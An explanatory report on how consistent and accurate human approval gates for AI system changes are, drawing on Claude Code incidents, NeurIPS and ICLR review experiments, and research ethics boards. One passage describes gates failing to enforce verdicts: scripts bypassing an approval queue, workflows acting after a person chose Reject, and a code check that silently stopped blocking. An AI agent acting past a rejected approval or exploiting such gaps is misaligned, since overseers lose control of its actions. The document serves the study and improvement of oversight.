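# How reliable are human approval decisions for changes to AI systems?

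## Approval gates and how their reliability is measured

An approval gate holds back a change to an AI system until named people have reviewed it and given a verdict. Developers may place one before releasing a retrained model, editing the instructions a model works under, or giving an agent (a model that acts through software tools) access to something new. They hope the reviewers will catch harms that the tests missed. How far a developer can rely on a gate depends both on whether different reviewers would reach the same verdict on the same change and on whether that verdict is right.

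In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had to decide whether to release a small change to Claude Code, its programming agent. The change added two sentences to the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before anything the user types. Because the forthcoming model, Opus 4.7, was wordy, the sentences limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless a task needed more. Staff had tested the edit for several weeks, and no score in their set of evaluations had fallen.

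The prompt edit was released on 16 April. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, engineers then ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines of the prompt to see what each one did, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models. They withdrew the edit on 20 April. Approving it was wrong, though reasonable given the original test results, and most people who saw those results would probably have approved it too.

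### What a gate consists of

Approval gates can cover several kinds of change to an AI system. Retraining changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and can affect almost any part of that behaviour. Editing the system prompt changes only text. Changing an agent's tools or permissions widens what it can do, and some products already ask the user to approve such changes one at a time. OpenAI's Codex, an example in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), asks before it extends its access beyond its sandbox, the closed area it normally works in. A change to a safeguard might raise the score at which a filter blocks a dangerous request, so that the filter blocks fewer of them. Changes can also be made to code, including the software around a model. When agents write the code, people often review it as pull requests, which are proposed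 edits that someone must accept before they join the main codebase. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studies people who do this work.

Whatever the change, a gate needs evidence, reviewers, a decision rule, a verdict and some mechanism that enforces the verdict.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) describes what evidence a reviewer might get for changes proposed by agents that run computer networks. The reviewer gets a fixed bundle instead of a chat transcript. It contains the proposed change, the conditions it assumes, the checks already completed, a staged rollout plan, the triggers for undoing the change, and pointers to the underlying records. A complete bundle can still mislead if its evidence is accurate but too narrow, as it was for the word cap.

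*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that a person can play in an automated decision process, including correcting errors, bearing responsibility and adding friction. Consistency and accuracy mainly measure how well a reviewer corrects errors. A reviewer who never finds a fault may still serve in the other roles, so a poor record at finding faults does not by itself make an approval gate pointless.

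The decision rule combines several opinions into one verdict, by majority, by unanimity, by a single veto, or by an average score that must reach a threshold. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, distinguishes rules that apply a threshold to each case from rules that rank a batch and pass the best of it. The distinction matters for comparisons with other fields, because a conference with room for a fixed number of papers has to rank them, while a gate on AI changes can approve everything that arrives in a week, or nothing.

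Reviewers can usually approve a change, approve it with conditions, or reject it, and a gate may also let them record it as unresolved. Large changes are sometimes rejected outright. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, Astra 6.1, because internal testing had found it below the company's safety standards, according to AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). A gate also needs a rule for when nobody answers in time. The system can then ask again, fall back on a safe default, or abandon the action, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The same guide sorts actions into those an agent may take freely, those it may take while notifying the user, and those that must wait for explicit approval. Only the last kind has an approval gate in the sense used here, because a notification does not delay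 the action.

An approval gate can fail to enforce a reviewer's decision without anyone noticing. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026), an audit of agent software, reports that seven of 300 approved actions remained unfinished and that four public workflows built with the automation tool n8n carried out the protected action after a person had chosen Reject. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes two failures in Jarmak's own systems. Scripts could bypass a human approval queue when some of its components were missing, and a check meant to block code changes stopped blocking them when the machine lacked one program. Jarmak borrows four conditions for an effective gate from a framework by Sterz and colleagues that has not yet been tested empirically. The reviewer must be able to stop or alter the action, have access to the evidence before the action takes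 effect, be free from forced defaults and unmanageable queues, and intend to do the job.

### Consistency and accuracy

Consistency, which statisticians call reliability, is how often independent reviewers or panels give the same verdict on the same case. Accuracy, or validity, is how often the verdict is right, judged by the change's actual effects.

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. When everyone on a panel makes the same error, this shared bias raises agreement while lowering accuracy. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic shipped code that was meant to clear a model's old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the code kept clearing it at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed multiple human and automated reviews, as well as several kinds of test. When Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer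 on the same change, Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code repositories, while the older Opus 4.6 missed it. Missing context may therefore have been part of the problem, and an extra reviewer with the same files would have lacked it too.

Two panels that are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of cases, so highly accurate panels are also consistent with each other. But the members of an accurate panel can still disagree often. Suppose nine reviewers each judge correctly 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. Any two of them will agree on only 68% of changes (both right on 64%, both wrong on 4%), yet the majority of the nine will be right on 98%. In Arbuzov's model, averaging a panel's judgments cancels noise (the members' separate chance errors) but not bias (the errors they share).

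Whether an approval was right also depends on the standard used to judge it. On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long spells of thinking could make the program look frozen. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much less delay on most tasks. It had measured the effect of the change fairly well but misjudged what users wanted. They disliked the tradeoff, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

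A wrong verdict is either a false approval, which lets a harmful change through, or a false rejection, which blocks a harmless one. False approvals may come to light, as the word cap did within four days. A rejected change never runs, so usually nobody finds out whether it would have done harm. This is one reason so much research on gates measures consistency, which can be done by having a second panel judge the same cases, without knowing which verdicts were right. Whenever two panels split, one of them is wrong, so panels that split on 12% of cases must have an average error rate of at least 6%. Agreement sets no upper limit on error, because both panels can be wrong about the same case.

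### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of consistency is the share of cases on which two panels agree. This share overstates consistency when both panels approve most cases or both reject most cases. In an invented example, two panels judge the same 100 changes and each approves 90.

| | Panel B approves | Panel B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A approves | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Panel A rejects | 6 | 4 | 10 |
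| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The panels agree on 88 changes out of 100. Now imagine two panels that never read the changes and simply approve nine in ten at random. Both would approve 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them and both would reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, measures how far the real panels got from that chance level towards perfect agreement:

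kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find that kappa is easier to understand in terms of disagreement. The two panels disagreed on 12% of changes, while panels deciding at random would disagree on 18%. This is one third less disagreement than expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.33.

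For the person whose change is up for approval, the more useful number is probably the rerun rate, which is the share of one panel's approvals, or of its rejections, that a second panel would repeat. When both panels reject equally often, this is the same quantity as the "specific agreement" of Vanbelle and colleagues. Panel B repeats 84 of panel A's 90 approvals, or 93%, but only 4 of its 10 rejections. Anyone whose change panel A rejected would have good reason to ask for another panel, since it would approve the change six times in ten. The raw agreement of 88% hides the low repeat rate for rejections because most of the decisions are approvals.

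Critics of kappa point out that it can be low or even negative when one verdict is much more common than the other, even if the raters agree on nearly everything. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* gives example scenarios, and in the calculations of *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the effect becomes visible once the common verdict passes about 60% of cases. The table above has this kind of imbalance. Its hundred pairs of verdicts give a kappa of 0.33, or 0.76 if chance is defined as a fair coin toss. AC1, an alternative measure that stays close to raw agreement, is 0.85 for the same table.

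For a gate, the low figure seems the most useful of the three. A gate is meant to stop some changes, and the panels do not agree much on which ones. If each panel rejected five changes in 100 and they never rejected the same one, they would still agree 90% of the time, with a kappa of about −0.05. That kappa describes the gate fairly, though high agreement with a low kappa may look like a paradox in a clinic where nearly everyone is healthy. The criticism does imply that kappas from streams with different approval rates are not directly comparable, as Jarmak also warns, and that a kappa should be reported with the approval rate. If both panels approve everything, they agree perfectly but kappa is undefined, because the formula divides by zero.

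Kappa can also change a lot when the numbers are small. Jarmak calculates a kappa of 0.44 for a table almost identical to the one above, with 85 joint approvals, 5 joint rejections and 10 splits. A single panel swapping its verdicts on two changes would turn one table into the other. Vanbelle and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which five obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. Kappa is 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.67. One obstetrician marks 12 recordings as abnormal, while the others mark between 6 and 9, and kappa rises to 0.75 when that obstetrician is excluded. A low kappa can therefore come from one unusually strict reviewer as well as from general confusion, and the two would need different remedies.

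Many reviewers give scores, such as a risk rating from 0 to 10. The reliability of scores is usually measured with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the cases rather than the reviewers. If ten people each rate the risk of the same fifty changes, the ratings will vary because some changes are riskier than others, some people rate more harshly, and each person's judgment varies from day to day. If real differences between the changes account for a third of the variation, the intraclass correlation is 0.33. The closer it is to 1, the more a rating depends on the change itself rather than on who rated it and when.

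The intraclass correlation also depends on the mix of cases. Reviewers who make errors of the same size will get a lower correlation when the changes are much alike, because the real differences between them are smaller. A developer whose automatic tests remove the plainly bad changes should therefore expect less agreement among the people who judge the rest, even if those people are as careful as before. For yes-or-no verdicts on more than about 20 cases, Cohen's kappa is close to an intraclass correlation, so readers can loosely compare the two.

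### When harmful changes are rare

Suppose we know which of 1,000 changes are harmful, and there are 20 of them. The gate blocks 80% of the harmful changes and 10% of the harmless ones.

| | Rejected | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Of the 1,000 changes, 20 are harmful. The reviewers reject 16 of these and approve the other 4. They also reject 98 of the 980 harmless changes, so only 16 of their 114 rejections, or 14%, are correct, even though they are fairly good at telling harmful changes from harmless ones. This happens because the base rate, the share of changes that are harmful, is low. If 200 of the 1,000 changes were harmful, reviewers with the same error rates would be right in two-thirds of their rejections.

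Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. This gate gives the right verdict on 898 changes out of 1,000, while approving everything would give the right verdict on 980 but stop no harmful changes. The gate prevents 16 harmful changes and needlessly blocks 98 harmless ones, about six for each harmful change prevented. It is worth having if an average harmful change does more than about six times as much damage as an unnecessary block. That may be a close call for faulty updates to a coding tool, but it is very unlikely to be one for changes to a safeguard against catastrophic misuse.

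Reviewers can always catch more harmful changes by being stricter, and signal detection theory separates strictness from skill. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the theory to people who check AI-assisted work. It measures skill as d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. This gate blocks 80% of harmful changes (the hit rate) and 10% of harmless ones (the false-alarm rate), so d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. Equally skilled reviewers would have to block about 32% of the harmless changes to catch 95% of the harmful ones. They would stop three more harmful changes and block about 210 more harmless ones. If a manager scores reviewers only on the harmful changes they catch, a reviewer who rejects everything will get the top score.

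Rare harm also lowers consistency. If a second panel with identical error rates reviewed the same 1,000 changes and made its mistakes independently, it would repeat only about 23 of the 114 rejections, or one in five. Kappa would be near 0.10, even though each panel catches 80% of harmful changes. Low agreement in a stream of mostly harmless changes is therefore weaker evidence of incompetence than it looks. About 13 of the 23 changes that both panels reject would be harmful, so a second rejection raises the chance that the first was right from 14% to 57%. However, a rule that required both panels to reject a change would let through about seven harmful changes instead of four. If the panels shared a bias, they would agree more often, and a second rejection would be weaker evidence of harm.

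A developer would find it hard to measure its own catch rate by watching ordinary work. If about 2% of changes are harmful, a random sample of 100 will contain about two harmful ones, and Jarmak points out that missing one of them moves the estimated catch rate by 50 percentage points. Jarmak proposes building a test set with, for example, 40 known defects, 40 borderline cases and 40 routine ones, then weighting the results to match the real proportions.

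### Three human gates for comparison

Few gates on AI changes have figures of this kind behind them. Three older kinds of gate have drawn more study.

In peer review, experts decide which scientific papers to publish and which research proposals to fund. Peer review offers the most direct test of consistency because the AI conference NeurIPS has twice sent the same submissions to two separate committees. The committees often disagreed about what to accept.

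An institutional review board (IRB), called a research ethics committee in some countries, must approve research on human subjects before it begins. Like reviewers of AI changes, its members look for possible harm to people. When one study runs at several hospitals, several boards may review it, and researchers can then compare what each board requires.

In stage-gate product development, managers decide at set points whether a project continues. They work for the company that has already spent money on the project and hopes to sell the result. Most people who approve changes inside an AI developer are in the same position.

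## Agreement on accept or reject: evidence from peer review

NeurIPS first ran its duplicate-committee experiment in 2014. The programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, randomly selected about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions and had two committees judge each paper separately. They split the reviewers at random, but split the area chairs, who oversee a paper's reviews and help decide whether to accept it, by hand so that each committee had the expertise it needed. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process.

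By 2021 submissions had grown more than fivefold, to 9,122, and many researchers complained that review had become noisier. That year's chairs ran a larger version of the experiment, which Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. The chairs duplicated a random tenth of the submissions. For each of these papers, they recruited two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then split these people at random between the two copies. The committees did not know about the second copy, but the submitting authors did and answered each set of reviews separately. When the first reviews came out, 882 of the duplicated papers were still under consideration.

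| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Both rejected, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Split | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Acceptances the other committee repeated | 51% | 49% |
| Rejections the other committee repeated | 82% | 85% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The 2021 committees accepted 22.7% of the papers on average. Two committees accepting papers at random at that rate would have split on 35.1% of them, so the real ones removed about a third of the disagreement expected by chance:

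kappa = 1 − (0.230 / 0.351) = 0.34

Even this slightly overstates the agreement, because the count of agreements includes 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764, or 26.6%, and kappa falls to 0.31.

Most people remember the experiments for the finding that about half of the papers accepted by one committee would have been rejected by the other. Before the 2014 results came out, Cortes predicted that the committees would disagree on 25% of papers and Lawrence predicted 20%, while the median answer to a public forecasting question was around 30%. The actual figure, 26%, was roughly what people had expected, yet many of them were surprised that rerunning the conference would have replaced half of its programme. Both figures describe the same 43 papers, which make up a much larger share of acceptances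 than of rejections because fewer papers were accepted.

If every paper has one right verdict, one committee was wrong on each split, so the 2021 committees erred on at least 11.5% of papers on average, half the split rate. But some papers may not have a right verdict. The split rate drops to 16.0% if committees that marked their verdict as open to change count as agreeing with a neighbouring verdict. Beygelzimer and colleagues later showed area chairs the other committee's reviews and received comments on 99 of the 203 splits. In 48% of the answers, the respondent called the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement. Another 45% stood by the original decision, and 7% sided with the other committee. In some cases, one committee had found a serious fault, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

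The design's one known weakness is that some authors wrote a careful reply only for the copy with the better scores, which may have made the committees disagree more often. In 50 pairs, the authors commented only on that copy. But the conference eventually accepted just two of those papers, so the committees can have disagreed on only a few of the 50.

On 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous. Anyone who saw only one committee's votes would have thought the right decision was clear. A unanimous panel is better evidence than a divided one, but its members' votes are not independent, because they have read the same author replies and talked to each other.

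### Rare verdicts are harder to repeat

Most accepted papers at NeurIPS appear as posters, and a few get a talk, either an oral or a shorter spotlight. In 2021 one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for talks, the other chose 25, and they agreed on 3. In *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, their first report of the results, Beygelzimer and colleagues note that more than half of the spotlights recommended by either committee were rejected by the other. All six papers recommended as orals were accepted by the other committee as posters.

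The area chairs had also marked which acceptances they would readily downgrade and which rejections they would readily upgrade. This let Beygelzimer and colleagues work out what would have happened if the conference had been stricter or more lenient.

| Share of papers accepted | Accepted papers the other committee would reject | The same if both chose at random | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1% (talks only) | 88.8% | 96.9% | 0.08 |
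| 16.0% (without the doubtful posters) | 63.2% | 84.0% | 0.25 |
| 22.7% (actual verdicts) | 50.6% | 77.3% | 0.34 |
| 34.4% (with the near misses) | 42.7% | 65.6% | 0.35 |

A stricter conference would have been more arbitrary, even after allowing for chance. A paper's score depends partly on its merit and partly on which reviewers it gets. The papers one committee ranks highest tend to be good papers that also got generous reviewers. A second committee has different reviewers, and many other papers are nearly as good, so some of those rank highest instead. A more lenient conference would have been barely more consistent than the actual one.

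Strictness may not explain the whole drop. Area chairs chose the talks partly for their interest to a broad audience, which Beygelzimer and colleagues suspect is a more subjective task than scoring a paper. Whether agreement drops also depends on how much the cases differ in quality. Two panels could easily agree on the worst 3% of changes to an AI system if those changes were far worse than the rest, but they would have the same trouble as the NeurIPS committees if the changes were only slightly worse than the next 10%.

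NeurIPS reviewers could also flag a paper for ethics review, for instance because of privacy problems or harmful uses. This part of the experiment is closer to an approval gate because the reviewers were looking for possible harm. One committee flagged 23 of the 882 papers and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were flagged by both. The committees differed on 39 papers, or 4.4%, compared with the 5.0% expected if they had flagged papers at random at those rates, which gives a kappa of about 0.11. They agreed on the other 96%, but almost all of those were papers that neither had flagged.

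These counts are consistent with two quite different explanations. If every flag was justified and the committees noticed problems independently, the overlap of 3 would imply that roughly 170 papers deserved a flag and that each committee caught only about 13% of them. If each committee instead caught 80% of the deserving papers, there could have been only about five such papers, and about 19 of the first committee's 23 flags were unnecessary. Both estimates are rough because the overlap is so small, and the truth may well be a mixture of the two. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to reviewers' uncertainty about which papers they were supposed to flag.

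### Journals and research funders

NeurIPS compared whole committees, while most other research compares single reviewers, who agree less. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies of journal review covering 19,443 manuscripts. The mean intraclass correlation was 0.34 and the mean kappa was 0.17. The true correlation may be lower, because larger studies tended to find less agreement. Giving those studies more weight lowers the estimate to 0.23.

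Grant reviewers are no more reliable. Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding (2017), in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, cite single-reviewer reliabilities of about 0.2. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found intraclass correlations between 0.18 and 0.29 for a single review.

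Averaging several reviews raises these figures. If one review has reliability r and the reviewers' errors are independent, the average of k reviews has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

which statisticians call the Spearman–Brown formula. Four reviews with a reliability of 0.2 each have a combined reliability of 0.8 / 1.6 = 0.5. This is close to what happened at NeurIPS, where the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021. The Norwegian funders used three to five reviewers per application on average and reached 0.50 to 0.65. To reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, they would have needed between 8 and 14. Few developers could put that many qualified people on every change.

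Low reliability does not always mean careless or arbitrary reviewing. In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues reported low agreement among reviewers who had scored the same applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). How far such a result counts against the reviewers depends on which applications they scored. In 2021 Elena Erosheva, Patrícia Martinková and Carole Lee showed that measured reliability will often be zero when the proposals cover only a narrow range of quality, and they warned against interpreting this as arbitrariness. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) summarises both studies.

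For example, reviewers for the Foundation Dam, one of the Norwegian funders, gave the closest scores of all four groups, on average about half a point from the mean on a seven-point scale. But they also had the lowest intraclass correlation, 0.18, because scores differed little from one application to another.

This may also help explain a study that seems to contradict the rest. In *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015) found very high agreement among reviewers of proposals to a European research programme. They suggest that the proposals' high quality may be part of the reason. According to Hesselberg and colleagues, the study used the average deviation between scores, the measure on which Dam also did best. Reviewers can give a set of strong proposals nearly identical scores without being able to tell which are the strongest.

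The decisions are still unstable when the range is narrow. If a funder has to choose among applications that reviewers cannot tell apart, the outcome will depend on who reviews them, however competent the reviewers are. The range mainly affects the remedy, because better reviewers would help where the judging is poor but can do little where the cases are nearly equal.

### Why reviewers differ

Differences in how harsh or lenient reviewers are account for less than a tenth of the variation in the 2014 scores, according to a model fitted by Cortes and Lawrence. The model splits each score into three parts: the paper's quality as all its reviewers saw it, the reviewer's general generosity, and that reviewer's own opinion of that paper. The variances of these parts are 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. With generosity removed, about half of the variation is opinion that the other reviewers did not share.

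Hesselberg and colleagues similarly found that correcting grant reviewers' scores for each reviewer's overall strictness would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. Disagreement was about 15% higher among reviewers whom a funder had picked for their knowledge of an application's field than among panel members, perhaps because they knew more about the points on which specialists differ, or because funders sent them harder cases. In a survey of NeurIPS authors, even co-authors disagreed roughly a third of the time about which of their joint papers was better.

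Reviewers also notice different things. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the public reviews of 298 accepted papers from the 2021 experiment. Liu and colleagues used a language model to break the reviews into 23,920 claims and match those that made the same point. Only 34.3% of one committee's claims also appeared in some form in the other committee's reviews, and 11.9% had an exact counterpart. Of the issues raised, 81% came from just one reviewer each. Liu and colleagues estimate that reviewers from the same pool would eventually raise about 90 issues for a typical paper. One reviewer raises about 6% of these, and a committee about 18%.

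The overlap might be higher among all submissions, because disputed papers make up a far larger share of this sample than of the conference as a whole. The 2021 committees had split on 199 of these 298 papers, and those 199 entered the conference because one acceptance was enough.

Liu and colleagues had a language model check the criticisms of 101 of the papers against each paper's text. Criticisms that both committees made were correct no more often than those that only one made. Area chairs nevertheless relied on repetition. An issue that one reviewer raised had a 5.7% chance of appearing in the area chair's decision note, compared with 56.5% for an issue that three or more raised, and whether the issue was correct made no difference to its chance of appearing.

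The check classed 18.2% of the concrete claims as clearly wrong, but it used the final versions of the papers, and authors may already have fixed some of the faults. The verdicts also came from a model, which got 48 of 50 test cases right. If criticisms of AI changes follow the same pattern, a fault that only one reviewer reports is worth checking, because the other reviewers' failure to report it is weak evidence that it isn't real.

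### A larger pool and a weaker first reading

Submissions to NeurIPS rose more than fivefold between the 2014 and 2021 experiments, with no visible loss of consistency. However, the first experiment was small, so consistency could have changed modestly in either direction. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) gives 95% confidence intervals for the split rate of 19% to 33% in 2014 and 20% to 26% in 2021.

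Arbuzov and colleagues looked for a change at ICLR, another large AI conference, which publishes its reviewers' ratings. They examined the ratings reviewers gave before any discussion for the 2023 to 2027 conferences, the last of which released its reviews in autumn 2026. No second committee judged these papers, so Arbuzov and colleagues estimated what one would have done. They fitted a model in which each rating combines a paper's quality with random error, then simulated conferences that accept the top 32% of papers by average rating.

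| ICLR | 2023 | 2025 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed (counted) | 4,833 | 11,423 | 40,458 |
| Reviews per paper (counted) | 3.75 | 4.05 | 3.09 |
| Correlation between two reviews of a paper (fitted model) | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Accepted papers that a rerun would accept again (simulated) | 56% | 54% | 47% |
| Papers in the top tenth that miss out (simulated) | 13% | 16% | 25% |

"Quality" in this model means whatever independent reviewers' judgments of a paper have in common, so a taste or mistake they all share counts as quality.

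The signal weakened because the ratings of different papers moved closer together, not because reviewers disagreed more. From 2023 to 2025, when the rating scale stayed the same, the estimated variance between papers fell from 0.73 to 0.49, while the variance among the ratings of a single paper fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05. Ratings of 8, a clear accept, dropped from 12.0% to 7.8% of the total, and by 2025 six in ten ratings were a 5 or a 6, just below or just above the acceptance threshold. Erosheva and colleagues warned about this narrow range, which here appears across a whole conference. The ratings don't show whether the papers became more alike or reviewers became reluctant to give high marks.

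In the simulations, the share of accepted papers that belonged in the top 32% by quality fell by 5.4 percentage points between 2026 and 2027, mostly because of decisions about the review process. The extra noise accounts for 0.7 points. The other 4.7 came from ICLR's move from six rating levels to four and from missing reviews. Papers had about three reviews each instead of four when Arbuzov and colleagues collected the data, and later reviews may have closed some of the gap.

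Huang studied ICLR's final ratings from 2017 to 2025 and found no reliable rise in the instability of decisions. One version of the analysis, with two reviewers per paper, showed an increase of 0.62 percentage points a year, but about two-thirds of it disappeared when Huang included withdrawn papers, and the remainder was not statistically significant. Arbuzov and colleagues also found no trend in the final ratings. They found that only the first, independent readings became less informative, so what happens between the first and final ratings matters a good deal.

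### What discussion does to agreement

After the first reviews at ICLR, authors reply and reviewers talk to each other. Among papers that stayed in the process in 2025, the correlation between two reviewers' ratings of the same paper rose from 0.15 before this discussion to 0.33 after it. Both figures were calculated directly from the ratings, without a model.

Reviewers raised 30% of their 2025 ratings and lowered 1.5%. They raised about half of the ratings that were more than 2.5 points below the paper's other reviews, but lowered only one in twenty of those at least that far above. Most of the raised ratings were on papers that the conference later accepted.

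Reviewers may have changed their ratings because the authors' replies convinced them, or because they were outnumbered. To isolate the second motive, Arbuzov and colleagues simulated first-round ratings for papers whose quality they knew. They then changed each rating the way real reviewers had changed ratings with the same starting value and a similar distance from the others. These changes carried no new information about the papers. Agreement in the simulated 2025 conference still rose from 0.15 to 0.26, an increase more than half as large as the real one. But the share of chosen papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. About a third of the newly chosen papers belonged there, compared with half of those they displaced.

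A low rating from one reviewer is evidence against a paper. If that reviewer raises the rating to match the majority, the average no longer reflects that evidence, and the paper can overtake one with steadier support. The simulation shows that reviewers can agree more while making worse choices, but it cannot establish that this happened at ICLR, because real replies sometimes correct a mistaken review.

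Experiments with separate committees test more directly whether discussion helps reviewers see a paper's true merit. If it does, two committees that each discuss the same paper should agree more afterwards. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores rose only from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 after it. Some authors put uneven effort into their replies, which may have masked a small gain.

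In two grant studies that Arbuzov and colleagues summarise, discussion did not improve agreement between panels. In a 2017 experiment by Pier and colleagues with NIH applications, reviewers on the same panel agreed more after discussion, but different panels agreed less. Mikael Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) had two panels judge 65 medical proposals, and kappa between the panels was 0.23 both for the verdicts reached after discussion and for the averages of the reviewers' scores.

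Discussion may help in other ways, such as by helping authors improve a paper, but a panel's agreement after a meeting is poor evidence of its reliability. Hesselberg and colleagues make the same point about funding panels, where members may defer to a senior colleague or to the first opinion they hear. To find out how consistent its approval gate is, a developer would need the verdicts that reviewers reached before they talked, or a second panel to judge the same changes.

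### How much of the outcome is luck

Conference review committees agree more often than they would by chance, although researchers often call the process a lottery. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers in 2021, a paper that one committee accepted had a 49% chance of acceptance by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that one committee rejected. If the committees had chosen papers at random, both figures would have been about 23%.

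Luck matters most near the acceptance threshold. In the simulated 2027 conference of Arbuzov and colleagues, the median accepted paper is better than 75% of all submissions and the median rejected paper is better than 38%, while a paper right at the threshold is accepted 41% of the time. About six papers in ten are so close to the threshold that the distance between it and their expected rating is smaller than the ordinary scatter of three ratings.

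To test accuracy rather than consistency, Cortes and Lawrence counted the citations that the 2014 submissions had received seven years later. Among the 414 papers at the conference, the reviewers' quality scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers that they could trace, the correlation was weak but significant (0.22). They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

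This seems encouraging, because approving or rejecting AI changes mostly requires the first of those skills. Grant reviewers show a similar pattern. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the weaker applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones.

However, agreement on rejections is high partly because most papers are rejected. In 2021, committees choosing at random would have repeated 77% of each other's rejections. The accepted papers also had a narrower range of scores than the full set of submissions, which weakens any correlation between scores and citations. Citations are only a rough measure of a paper's worth, and acceptance itself may increase them by making the paper more visible. Even so, the most cited of the rejected papers had more citations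 than all but two of the papers that the 2014 committees accepted.

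## Agreement on the conditions of approval: evidence from research ethics boards

An institutional review board is a closer model for approving AI changes than a conference is, because it applies a fixed standard and has no quota. Its members look for possible harm, as NeurIPS reviewers did when they flagged papers for ethics review, but they work from a written list. US federal rules require them to find, among other things, that a study minimises risks to participants, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits, and that participants will give informed consent.

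The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, describes the ethics review process in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). Some research, such as anonymous surveys, is exempt from review. If a study's risks are no greater than those of daily life or a routine medical examination, it may qualify for expedited review by one experienced board member. Riskier studies go to a meeting of the full board. Reviewers can approve a study, require modifications or disapprove it, and some boards also defer one when they need more information.

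Outright rejection seems to be rare. In a 1984 study that the National Academies summarise, Rowan Chlebowski counted one teaching hospital board's decisions on 168 new research plans, or protocols. The board approved 27.9% without comment and 64.4% with comments, deferred 7.7%, and rejected none.

### One protocol, many boards

*Variability among institutional review boards' decisions* (Silverman et al., 2001) compared 16 boards that had reviewed the same protocol for a trial of two ways to ventilate patients with acute lung injury. One board waived informed consent, five allowed consent by telephone, and three let prisoners take part.

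Federal rules also list the basic elements that a consent form must contain, so this part of the boards' decisions could be checked against a right answer. Only three of the 16 approved forms contained every element. Six lacked one, four lacked two, one lacked three and two lacked four. The omissions may not have harmed anyone, but 13 boards had approved a form that a reader could have found incomplete by checking it against the list.

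Green and colleagues (2006), quoted in Robertson's *Variability in Local IRB Regulation*, sought approval for an observational study at 43 medical centres run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They had designed the study to qualify for expedited review, and ten boards reviewed it that way. Another 31 required full review, one exempted the study although it did not qualify for exemption, and one rejected it as too risky. Two boards picked at random from the 42 that did not reject the study had a 59% chance of having chosen the same level of review.

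The boards' demands differed too. Twenty-three required sections in the consent form that did not apply to the study. Twelve requested provisions that directly increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them. About three-quarters of the sites required at least one resubmission, and the whole process took 4,680 hours of staff time. This account comes from researchers whom the boards had inconvenienced, and a board member might defend some of the demands, but the counts of review levels are harder to dispute.

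Robertson also cites a 2003 study by McWilliams and colleagues, in which 31 boards reviewed the same genetic study. They rated its risk anywhere from minimal to high. Seven gave it expedited review and 24 gave it full review, and each required between one and four consent forms.

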